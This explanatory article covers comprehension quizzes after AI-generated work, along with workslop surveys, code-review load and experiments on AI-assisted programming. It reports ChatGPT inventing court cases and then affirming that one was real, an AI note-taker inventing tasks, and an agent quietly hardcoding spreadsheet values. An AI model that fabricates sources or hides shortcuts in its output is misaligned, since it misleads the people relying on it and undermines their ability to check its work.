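# Comprehension checks after AI-generated work

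## What is a comprehension check after AI work, and what does it look for?

A comprehension check is a set of questions that a person answers about a finished piece of work, usually before using it or passing it on. An answer is right if it matches what the work actually contains or does, such as what a report says or what code does when it runs. Teachers have long used checks of this kind. Since 2025, some programmers have also used them when an AI system did the work and the person who asked for it has at most read it over. A wrong answer shows where that person has misunderstood the work.

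Nearly everyone who has written about comprehension checks builds software, and most of the research on them concerns software too, so the subject involves some programming terms. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little supervision. When a programmer asks an agent to change an existing program, the agent edits some of the program's files, often a handful among thousands. The diff lists the lines added to and removed from those files. On a team, the programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code, and colleagues read the diff and comment on it. If they accept, or merge, the pull request, the change becomes part of the program that everyone works on and that customers eventually use.

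### Three attempts or nine

Take an invented case. An online shop loses sales because the payment service sometimes fails to respond. The shop's programmer asks an agent to make up to 3 attempts when a card payment fails. The agent puts a small piece of new code, a wrapper, around the payment client, which is the part of the program that talks to the payment service. In the diff, a plus sign marks a line that the change adds and a minus sign a line that it removes:

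```
+ def charge_with_retry(card, amount):
+     for attempt in range(3):
+         result = payment_client.charge(card, amount)
+         if result.ok:
+             break
+     return result

- result = payment_client.charge(card, amount)
+ result = charge_with_retry(card, amount)
```

Even someone who has never programmed can see that the code tries to charge the card and stops when that works or after the third try. The programmer reads the diff, finds the requested change, and believes that one click on the payment button sends at most 3 requests.

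The wrapper can cause up to 9 requests. It calls the payment client up to 3 times, and the client, which is in a file the agent never touched, already makes up to 3 attempts per call. The believed behaviour (what the person thinks the system will do in a given case) is 3 requests, and the actual behaviour (what it does in that case) is 9. Rereading the diff doesn't help, because the client's own retries aren't in it. A test can miss the problem too. Programmers often replace the payment client with a stand-in during tests to avoid charging real cards, and a stand-in would record 3 calls and let the test pass.

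Engineers know well that retries multiply across layers of software. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a request that passes down five layers, each trying three times, which puts 243 times the load on the database at the bottom. It recommends retrying at a single point. The total also depends on whether a number refers to retries or attempts. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* counts 3 retries as 4 attempts, the original plus three more, so a programmer who had asked for "3 retries" on top of a client with 3 retries of its own would have got 16 requests.

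The nine requests may not produce nine charges. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, describes idempotency keys, which are labels that let the service recognise a repeated request and not carry it out again. Stripe's client software can add these keys automatically when it retries. But a program that retries across separate calls has to create one key and send it with every attempt, and the wrapper above makes separate calls without passing a key. If the client makes a new key for each call, and the payments go through but the replies get lost, a customer could pay 3 times. So this short diff supports at least two worthwhile questions: how many requests can one click send if the service never answers, and how many times can the customer pay?

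The same sort of mismatch occurs in real systems. In *I'm the new hire on a codebase I didn't write*, Berdy (2026) describes a quiz he built about the product he works on at Mergify, whose software controls when pull requests merge. He was contributing code to that product almost every day, but he got three of his first ten questions right. One that he missed concerned a freeze on merging, with an exception list that named two labels, "hotfix" and "urgent". Berdy believed that either label would exempt a pull request, but the software requires both. Ten answers from one recent hire are weak evidence about programmers in general, but as in the payment example, he had a definite belief about the software's behaviour that was wrong, and nothing had tested it until the quiz.

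People can also misunderstand a spreadsheet that an agent built for them. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a twelve-month sales forecast in which the monthly cancellation rate is an adjustable assumption. The agent builds formulas for the first six months but types fixed numbers into the last six. When asked what happens to December's figure if cancellations rise from 2% to 4%, the manager says it falls. Changing the cell shows that it stays the same. Alderson, a developer, uses a one-paragraph prompt to have an agent quiz him on his code. He recommends the same prompt for complex spreadsheets and sets of documents, but reports no results from either. A written report can't be run, so the questions have to be about its content, such as which figures are measurements and which are estimates.

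### Three things one might want to know

AI-generated work raises three separate questions: whether the work is correct, whether the person understands what it does, and whether they can accurately judge how well they understand it. Each has to be measured differently, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Tests and reviews check whether the work is correct, while a quiz checks what the person knows about it, whether or not it is correct. If the agent had noticed the client's own attempts and capped the total at 3, the code would do what the request asked, but a programmer who couldn't say what enforces the cap would still have a gap in their knowledge. With the faulty version, another programmer might know that one click can send 9 requests and merge the change anyway.

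Research on teaching distinguished between producing a working program and understanding it before coding agents existed. In *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) point out that students can get programs to work by trial and error, or by copying, without understanding them. Most grading assesses only the program, so they proposed asking students about their programs as well. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) put deliberately simple questions to engineering students whose programs had passed, and 27% got at least one wrong. The same gap seems to appear in work with agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), agent users scored lower on comprehension of the code they had made, and accuracy on the original task had little effect on comprehension.

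A wrong answer reveals a mismatch between what the person expects and what the work does, but it doesn't determine which should change. In the payment example, the answer "3" matches the request but not the code. Once the programmer knows about the 9 attempts, they can remove one layer of attempts or decide that 9 is acceptable.

Confidence has to be measured separately from correctness. Suppose two programmers both answer "3", but one is certain and the other adds that the client might have its own retry rule. They get the same mark, but the second would probably check before merging. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer can distinguish them. It measures calibration, which is how closely people's confidence in their understanding matches their measured understanding.

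Surveys of confidence can't show by themselves whether people understand AI-generated work. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Without a quiz, the survey can't show whether the confident quarter understood more than the rest or merely worried less. People can overestimate or underestimate their understanding. Alderson finds that his cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it, usually feels far worse than it is, and that a quiz calms him down.

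### From the classroom to the pull request

The idea of asking programmers what their code will do, then comparing their answers with what it actually does, goes back to at least 2021. *An Inquisitive Code Editor for Addressing Novice Programmers' Misconceptions of Program Behavior* (Henley, Ball and colleagues, 2021) describes an editor designed to question beginners as they work. It might ask how many times a loop will repeat and compare the reply with an automatic analysis of the code. The editor was meant to find misconceptions that programmers had not noticed, since existing debugging tools could already help explain odd behaviour once someone had spotted it. One example comes from a student's homework. The program was supposed to keep asking for "y" or "n" until it got one of them, but the student had told it to repeat as long as the reply differed from "y" or differed from "n". Every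 reply differs from at least one of the two, so the program asks forever.

In the same year, Lehtinen and colleagues proposed questions to ask after the work, once a student's program has passed its tests. They borrowed a model of program comprehension that separates knowledge of a program's text, of what happens when it runs, and of what it is for, at scales from a single element to the whole program. This gives a fair idea of what a check can look for. The programmer in the payment example knows the wrapper's text and purpose but not what happens when the program runs, specifically how two of its parts interact, though each part is easy to understand alone.

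Comprehension checks moved from students to AI output on 29 July 2025, when a developer called dkamm announced a tool on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in *Show HN* (2025). *PR Quiz* describes how the tool has an AI model write a quiz about a pull request and can stop a reviewer from releasing code that the reviewer doesn't understand. This makes the quiz a gate, a check that blocks the next step until the person passes it. In the forum discussion, dkamm explained that the first version drew its questions only from the changed code and the comments on it, so in the payment example it would miss the file that turns 3 into 9. Another participant described a bug in a former employee's code that neither of the code's two approvers could explain, so the problem is not limited to AI-generated code. A later tool, Yusuf's *PR Guard*, tests the person proposing the change instead of the reviewer.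 It asks three questions and blocks the pull request until an AI model judges that the answers show understanding.

Two accounts from July 2026 describe the practice as a working habit. Thariq Shihipar, who works on the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote the company's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), which collects ways to find out what one has overlooked, for use before, during and after an agent's work. The last of these is a quiz. Shihipar writes that after a long session the agent may have done much more than its user realised, and that reading diffs gives only "a light understanding" because much of the behaviour depends on existing code. He therefore asks the agent for a report on the change, with context, intuition and a quiz at the bottom, and merges the change only after he gets a perfect score.

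Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, requires the check earlier. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) says he doesn't send code to others until he can pass a five-question quiz on it, and he applies the same rule when reviewing theirs. In the spoken version of the talk, he recalls that the habit began after he sent a colleague a pull request he thought he had read and understood, then couldn't answer a very basic question she asked about it. He says the number of times the quiz has caught him is "shocking", but doesn't give a count. In his published instructions, *explain-diff*, he asks the agent to write medium-difficulty questions without "gotchas" and to explore the surrounding code when writing the background section. An explainer built that way might mention the payment client's own 3 attempts.

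Litt wants to understand AI-written code so that he can take part in the project. He sees a project as many rounds of work with an agent, where what a person learns in one round supplies ideas for the next. He thinks most people would say instead that humans must understand the code to verify it, but he regards verification as a yes-or-no question that agents are getting better at answering for themselves. On this view, the quiz would still be useful even if the agent never made a mistake. Litt calls it a speed regulator because it keeps the work from moving faster than his understanding.

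Shihipar's quiz is also a personal habit, and his team has been moving toward less human review. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked him and his colleague Cat Wu whether a human reviews every line of Claude Code. They replied that named owners still read all changes to the most critical parts, while an AI reviewer increasingly handles changes to the outer layers on its own. Wu said the aim is a world where "humans don't need to be in the loop".

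## What happens when AI output is passed on unread?

Litt and Shihipar quiz themselves before sharing their work, but many people who use AI don't check its output at all. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report from a global study that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. When they send that output to a colleague, the colleague has to find any mistakes.

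### How the checking moves to the recipient

Before generative AI, a polished report took effort to write, and the writer usually had to think about the subject along the way. Fahn and Li describe length, polish and coherence as imperfect but informative signals of effort, and busy readers could rely on them. An AI system will produce twelve coherent pages for anyone who asks, so readers can no longer tell from the polish whether anyone has thought about the content.

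Suppose the manager whose agent built a sales forecast with fixed numbers in the last six months sends it to the finance director without trying it out. The director sees twelve tidy columns and assumes the manager knows how the spreadsheet works, as a colleague who had built it by hand would. When the director raises the cancellation rate to see how bad the year could get, the last six months don't change, so the director plans spending around a forecast that is too optimistic.

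The manager could have found the fault in a minute, knowing that the cancellation rate was supposed to be adjustable. The director doesn't know what the manager asked for, what data the agent had, or whether it gave any warnings, so the same check takes longer. Everyone else who receives the file has to repeat the check or use the file unchecked. Quizzing the manager would have been enough here, because the question about December's figure would have exposed the fault before the manager passed the file on.

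Researchers who study software for group work have long known that a tool can save one person effort by making more work for another. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same complaint from a survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees about working with people and with AI. Of these, 187 said that a colleague who skips the review shifts the work to the recipient.

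Recipients do notice, and some senders respond by disguising the work. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI use in workplaces, describes a worker who edits AI-generated reports before sending them to colleagues, adding a grammatical error so that they look human-written. Another worker assumes that a colleague pastes every request into an AI system, and so writes the requests as prompts. Once people add errors on purpose, a reader can't learn much from rough writing either.

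### Workslop

In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (September 2025) gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Their figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, which the coaching company BetterUp ran with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025.

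BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% of these workers had received workslop in the past month, and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. It came most often from coworkers at the same level (40%), but some was sent by staff to managers (18%) or by managers to staff (16%). Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of US desk workers with similar figures, in which 38% received workslop and spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month on it.

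BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Those numbers agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, since applying it to all 10,000 would give about $22 million a year. The two hours aren't all extra work either, because colleagues also sent each other weak drafts before 2023. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist, says in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. All of these numbers rest on recipients' memories and guesses about which work came from an AI system.

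*Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53% of survey respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. One in ten said this was true of half or more of it. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) had earlier put the figure at 18% of AI users, so the share depends heavily on how it is counted. The senders' main explanation was that they were stretched too thin, and 41% said their leaders encouraged AI use without detailed instructions.

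These admissions limit how much quizzing the sender could help. Someone who knows that a memo is poor and sends it anyway has no mistaken belief for a quiz to reveal. They need more time, or a reason to care about the reader's time. A quiz would help more with senders who think the memo is fine because they have only skimmed it, but the survey doesn't show how many senders do this.

In one case from the January 2026 article, a manager put a researcher's findings into ChatGPT to generate tables and a discussion section, and the results were wrong. If the manager had read the new tables carefully, he or she would have passed a quiz on them even though the tables were wrong. To find the errors, somebody had to compare the tables with the researcher's original findings.

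### Invented sources in court and in a government report

The best-known legal example of this limit is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hurt his knee during a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that supported Mata's position, and it supplied several that did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research. He read the text for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

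Avianca's lawyers then tried to find the decisions and couldn't. When the judge ordered copies, Schwartz got the text of the supposed decisions from ChatGPT, and the two lawyers filed that too. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case closely follows the steps above. LoDuca believed someone had done the checking because the document was fluent and he trusted his colleague, so the opposing side and the court had to discover that no one had.

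LoDuca would probably have failed a quiz on what any of the cited cases had decided, which would have shown that he was signing something he hadn't studied. Schwartz might well have passed, because he had read what ChatGPT wrote about the cases and could have described their facts and outcomes as they appeared in the filing. He had even asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes, but he hadn't searched for the cases in a legal database.

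Such filings continued after the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and it held several hundred by the end of 2025. Courts and professional bodies have responded with rules about verification.

Consultants have made the same mistake. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia formally apologised for multiple AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government, as Lockey and Gillespie note. The firm also agreed to refund part of the fee. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quote from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed because the report credited a law professor there with a book Rudge had never heard of. The department that paid for the report had already published it, and most readers would not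 have known enough about the professor's work to notice.

Quizzing the consultants on their report would have done little about this, since they could have known its argument thoroughly without knowing that a reference was false. An answer key written from a document can only test agreement with that document. A source check tests whether the person has opened the cited work and found the claim there. That doesn't take much understanding, so an assistant with a library login could have found the errors in either case.

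### Can reviewers keep up?

Software teams have an advantage over most offices because they assign reviewers to read and check pull requests. But agents produce code much faster than people read it, and two surveys from autumn 2026 describe how reviewers are coping.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Half said they sometimes let an agent's code through with only a partial grasp of it because redoing it would have taken too long, and 46% feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or no longer saw as their own. The developers volunteered and described their own habits, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions,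 many because they were completed suspiciously fast. The percentages may not hold for developers in general.

The second survey covers what reviewers do when they know an AI system wrote the code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. When asked how they verify complicated logic, 52.6% said they trust the author's reasoning in a human's pull request, while only 15.0% said they trust AI output if the tests pass. The wording differs, which may explain part of the gap. If they thought part of a change was probably fine but couldn't verify it in time, 19.4% would block a human-written change until someone had settled the question, compared with 43.9% for an AI-written one.

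These reviewers no longer assume that the sender has checked. That protects the code, but the reviewer then has to do the thinking the author would once have done. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves was what most often convinced them they had checked enough, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. One respondent said that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to". Unclear ownership was also twice as likely to make them pause a review of AI-written changes (29.3% against 14.6%). A quiz that the sender had passed would address this complaint by giving the reviewer at least one person to ask.

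People usually report stricter habits in questionnaires than they follow when busy, so records of actual reviews are better evidence, though they are mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub and found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

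Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that review comments per thousand lines of code in leading open-source AI projects had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate. Both results can be true if reviewers still open almost every pull request but comment less on each line. A reviewer may also read carefully and write nothing, so comments are only a rough guide to attention.

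### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence that all this may be less harmful than it sounds comes from a single company. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI tools had written about 90% of them.

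AI may not account for all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after starting to use the tools, allowed for changes that affected everyone at once, and attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. They call the firm a near-best case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

Pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on as many pull requests a month as before but approved about twice as many without comment. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

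If unread code were full of serious faults, a larger share of this firm's pull requests should have been reverts, which undo an earlier change. But when the firm's output doubled, He and colleagues found that this share declined slightly. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because engineers would notice code that broke the product on the day it merged.

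It is harder to say what else the revert rate shows, partly because it is a share of a growing total. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times. A developer who used to make 100 pull requests, 5 of them reverts, would now make 180, 7 of them reverts. The share falls from 5% to about 4% even though there are more bad changes to undo. Each month's reverts also undo changes from earlier months, when the total was smaller, so while output is growing, the revert rate is slightly lower than the share of changes eventually reverted.

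A fault counts on this measure only if somebody runs into it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. The payment code with nine requests would do well, because it works perfectly until the payment service stops responding, which might take months. A programmer would then probably lower one of the two limits in a new pull request, which is a fix rather than a revert. He and colleagues also looked for fixes. In the 7 and 14 days after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. But their data couldn't show whether a fix touched the same files, and they didn't count repairs by other people or repairs after two weeks. They acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

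A revert rate also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the code, because code that works never needs reverting, even if nobody understands it. He and colleagues didn't test the developers' understanding, and their records contain no particular fault that a quiz could have caught. But a quiz could have shown whether the people who approved twice as many changes without comment still knew what those changes did, which the firm's figures can't show.

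### When nobody on the team knows

No programmer understands the whole of a large system. Teams manage because someone knows each part and the others know whom to ask. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) start from this point in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, and in their view a gap in one person's understanding does little harm until no colleague can fill it.

When people pass on AI output unread, a team gradually loses the colleagues who can explain its work. When people wrote code by hand, the author understood it, at least when they wrote it, and a reviewer who asked questions came to understand it too. If an agent writes the change, the author skims it and the reviewer approves it without comment, the team has a working feature that nobody can explain. The author and reviewer may each believe that the other can. The agent's own reasoning usually disappears when its session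 ends, unless someone saved it. Whoever asks for the next change then understands slightly less about the code it builds on.

Tavantzis and colleagues base their study on 76 sources, mostly articles by working developers, published between February 2025 and September 2026. The writers describe cognitive debt that builds up unnoticed while tests pass and features ship, and becomes apparent when someone has to change the code or deal with a failure. In one account, a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation because no one understands the system any more. The researchers searched for terms such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so their collection can show how people describe the problem but not how common it is, which they don't try to measure. Many of the writers are also responding to the same post by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, which made the term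 "cognitive debt" popular in early 2026.

A project lead in *The Fabricated Front* describes an AI note-taker that left out tasks people had been given in a meeting and invented others from passing remarks. When notes are available, fewer people attend, so fewer can tell when the notes are wrong. Quizzing an absent colleague on the notes wouldn't reveal the errors, because the colleague knows the meeting only from the notes. Checking the notes against a recording or with someone who attended would reveal them.

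A whole team can lose track of how its own system works. Willison (2026) quotes Storey's account of a student team she coached, which by week 7 or 8 of its project couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, no one could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. Her questions were in effect a late comprehension check. Asking them in week 3 would have revealed the problem while the students still had little to relearn.

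## How much do people understand of work an AI did for them?

Storey's students couldn't explain their own system, but one team can't show whether people working without AI would have done better. In five experiments published by November 2026, researchers gave programmers similar tasks with more or less help from AI, then tested their understanding. In three of them, people who had relied on AI understood less afterwards, and in the other two they scored about the same as people who hadn't.

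The experiments tested different kinds of knowledge. Two tested people on code they had just produced, which comes closest to a comprehension check. One tested what people had learned about a new programming tool, and two tested what they knew about an existing program after adding a feature to it. A person can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, like the programmer in the payment example, who knew the new wrapper but not the existing client.

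### Code people had just produced

*(Im)Paired Programming* gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. A randomly chosen half got an agent that edited the game's files directly and showed each edit as a diff. The other half got a chatbot that couldn't see their code, answered questions about syntax with snippets of a few lines, and refused to write the game for them. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The experiment compares a lot of AI help with a little, partly because the researchers doubted they could enforce a complete ban.

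Students who used an AI agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. All the students then took an unannounced 12-question quiz that an AI model had tailored to each student's code.

| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
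| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Agent users averaged about 67% across the four types, and chatbot users averaged about 84%.

The largest gap, in whether people could recognise their own code, is probably the least important. Agent users scored close to the 50% that guessing between two snippets would give, but both snippets do the same thing, and an operator can manage without knowing which one is in the file. It matters more that agent users often couldn't say what a main part of their game was for.

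The last row is the most relevant to comprehension checks because it covers the questions that asked students to predict behaviour. It shows no difference between the groups. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code. Both groups missed about a quarter of the questions, so the questions weren't trivial. With so few students and only three such questions each, the results are also compatible with a true gap of 15 percentage points in either direction.

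People who understand their code should find it easier to change. The researchers gave every student 20 minutes to add three features (a win for holding all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button) with only the syntax chatbot to help. The agent users started from more complete games, yet their scores on this task weren't significantly higher. A statistical model of the results suggests that two effects roughly cancelled out. Starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and understanding it less lowered them by about 20. The researchers couldn't assign people to understand more or less, so these figures are weaker evidence than the quiz scores.

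Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how well people understood code by having them look for faults in it. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat, and read the description of a third task without solving it. One task was to turn percentages into grades. Once a participant's two solutions passed tests, the experimenter planted four faults in each, such as a plus changed to a minus or a reversed condition. The participant then searched for faults in both solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, which contained five faults.

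People found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences in skill and task, the estimated time per fault was 32.5 seconds in self-written code, 41.6 in AI-assisted code and 87.2 in unseen code. The unadjusted averages are higher, at 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds, because a few very slow searches raise them.

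People were faster in code they had written themselves than in AI-assisted code, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), and its plausible range is about 1% to 38%. The advantage of AI-assisted over unseen code is much more certain. This matters when people pass on work unread, because it suggests that someone who produced code with an AI system, even if they wrote little of it, is better placed to find its faults than a colleague who has not seen it before.

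This experiment partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the faults in their own code because they remembered how it had looked before, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. Oertel and colleagues argue that memory and comprehension both affect how well someone can work on a system. That seems fair, but nobody tested the participants again weeks later, when the memories would have faded.

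The chat also saved a lot of time. People took 14 minutes and 31 seconds on average to write code with it and 24 minutes and 41 seconds alone, while searching the AI-assisted code for faults took only 30 seconds longer. For a single short piece of code, the time saved was about twenty times the extra time spent searching, but people also missed more of the faults. The balance could be quite different in a large system, where people may have to return to the same code many times and a missed fault can be expensive.

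Before searching for faults, 33 participants rated their understanding of each solution from 1 to 5. The ratings were somewhat informative, since each additional point went with about 20% less time per fault. However, 18 participants gave both solutions the same rating, although the group as a whole did worse on the AI-assisted code. Another 12 rated the self-written code higher, and 3 rated the AI-assisted code higher. The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* could also predict their results to some extent. Those who used the agent reported weaker understanding than the chatbot users, but preferred the agent anyway.

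### A library people were learning

Programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, and have to learn how each one works. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of that learning. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small exercises. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code that uses it, and finding errors in such code.

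Anthropic, where the study took place, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The effect size was 0.74, a little smaller than for the quiz on the browser game. InfoQ (2026) reported that AI users scored "17% lower". That is the gap in percentage points, and the AI users' score was about a quarter lower than the others'. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though InfoQ called the group mostly junior engineers. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

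The AI users weren't significantly faster. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant, which used up much of the time it could have saved. But all 26 AI users completed both exercises, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the exercises and had to resolve them, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so by fixing them people learned material that was later on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think this explains much of the difference. That's plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for instance by giving AI users broken code to repair.

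In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Researchers who can't watch their participants may well underestimate the effect of AI, because some people in the group without it are using it too.

Someone could know exactly what their own program does in both exercises and still score low on this quiz because they can't explain the ideas behind Trio. The result is evidence about a slower loss, in which people finish a task without learning what they would need to know to check the next one.

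### An existing program

Most professional programming consists of changing programs that other people wrote. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a web application of 3,818 lines and asked them to add two similar features, each within 30 minutes. The students built the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After each feature they answered eight questions about the application, such as which file a change would belong in or what would happen if someone removed a certain block of code. (Older write-ups of this study cite 18 participants; the revised version has 15.)

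With Copilot, the students completed the first part of the feature in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores averaged 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions.

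Everyone used Copilot in the second round, when they already knew their way around the application. That experience probably made them faster, so Copilot may account for only part of the speedup. As Qiao and colleagues point out, the experience should also have raised their comprehension scores, but the scores didn't rise. Copilot may therefore have held back some learning. Tiredness near the end of a session of almost two hours could also have kept the scores down, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

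Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a larger program and more time. They asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with about 250 files and gave them up to two hours. Eleven, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and the other 10 had only ordinary web searches. Afterwards, the students sketched how the relevant parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions about the details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ChatGPT group averaged 0.59 and the other group averaged 0.62.

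These two experiments were too small to rule out a substantial effect of AI on how well people know an existing program. In the online shop experiment, individual scores varied so much that even a gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found would not have been statistically significant with groups of 10 and 11 people.

There may also be a real difference between tests on the code people wrote and tests on the rest of the program. Someone who writes a feature by hand has to think about every line of it, but can ignore most of the program around it. Half an hour is too short to learn a program of several thousand lines, and the students without Copilot got only about half the points. If working by hand teaches people mainly about the code they write, AI would lower scores on that code more than scores on the rest of the program. No experiment has yet asked the same people both kinds of question.

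### Differences between AI users

In all five experiments, some people who used AI did well. The researchers looked at what those people had done differently, mostly from screen recordings and logs. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of their AI users into six styles of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
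| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first and fourth styles look almost identical until the assistant finishes writing the code. People using the first style then asked questions until they understood it. They took less than five minutes longer than those using the fourth and scored more than twice as high. Their questioning is the closest thing in the experiment to a comprehension check after the work, but the result rests on only two people, so it isn't strong support for the practice.

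Extra effort didn't seem to help when it went into retyping code or getting the assistant to solve problems. Nine participants pasted in the assistant's code and nine others typed it out by hand. The typists took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different. The slowest group in the table also had the lowest average score. They sent the assistant more requests than others did, but used them to get problems solved rather than to find out what had gone wrong.

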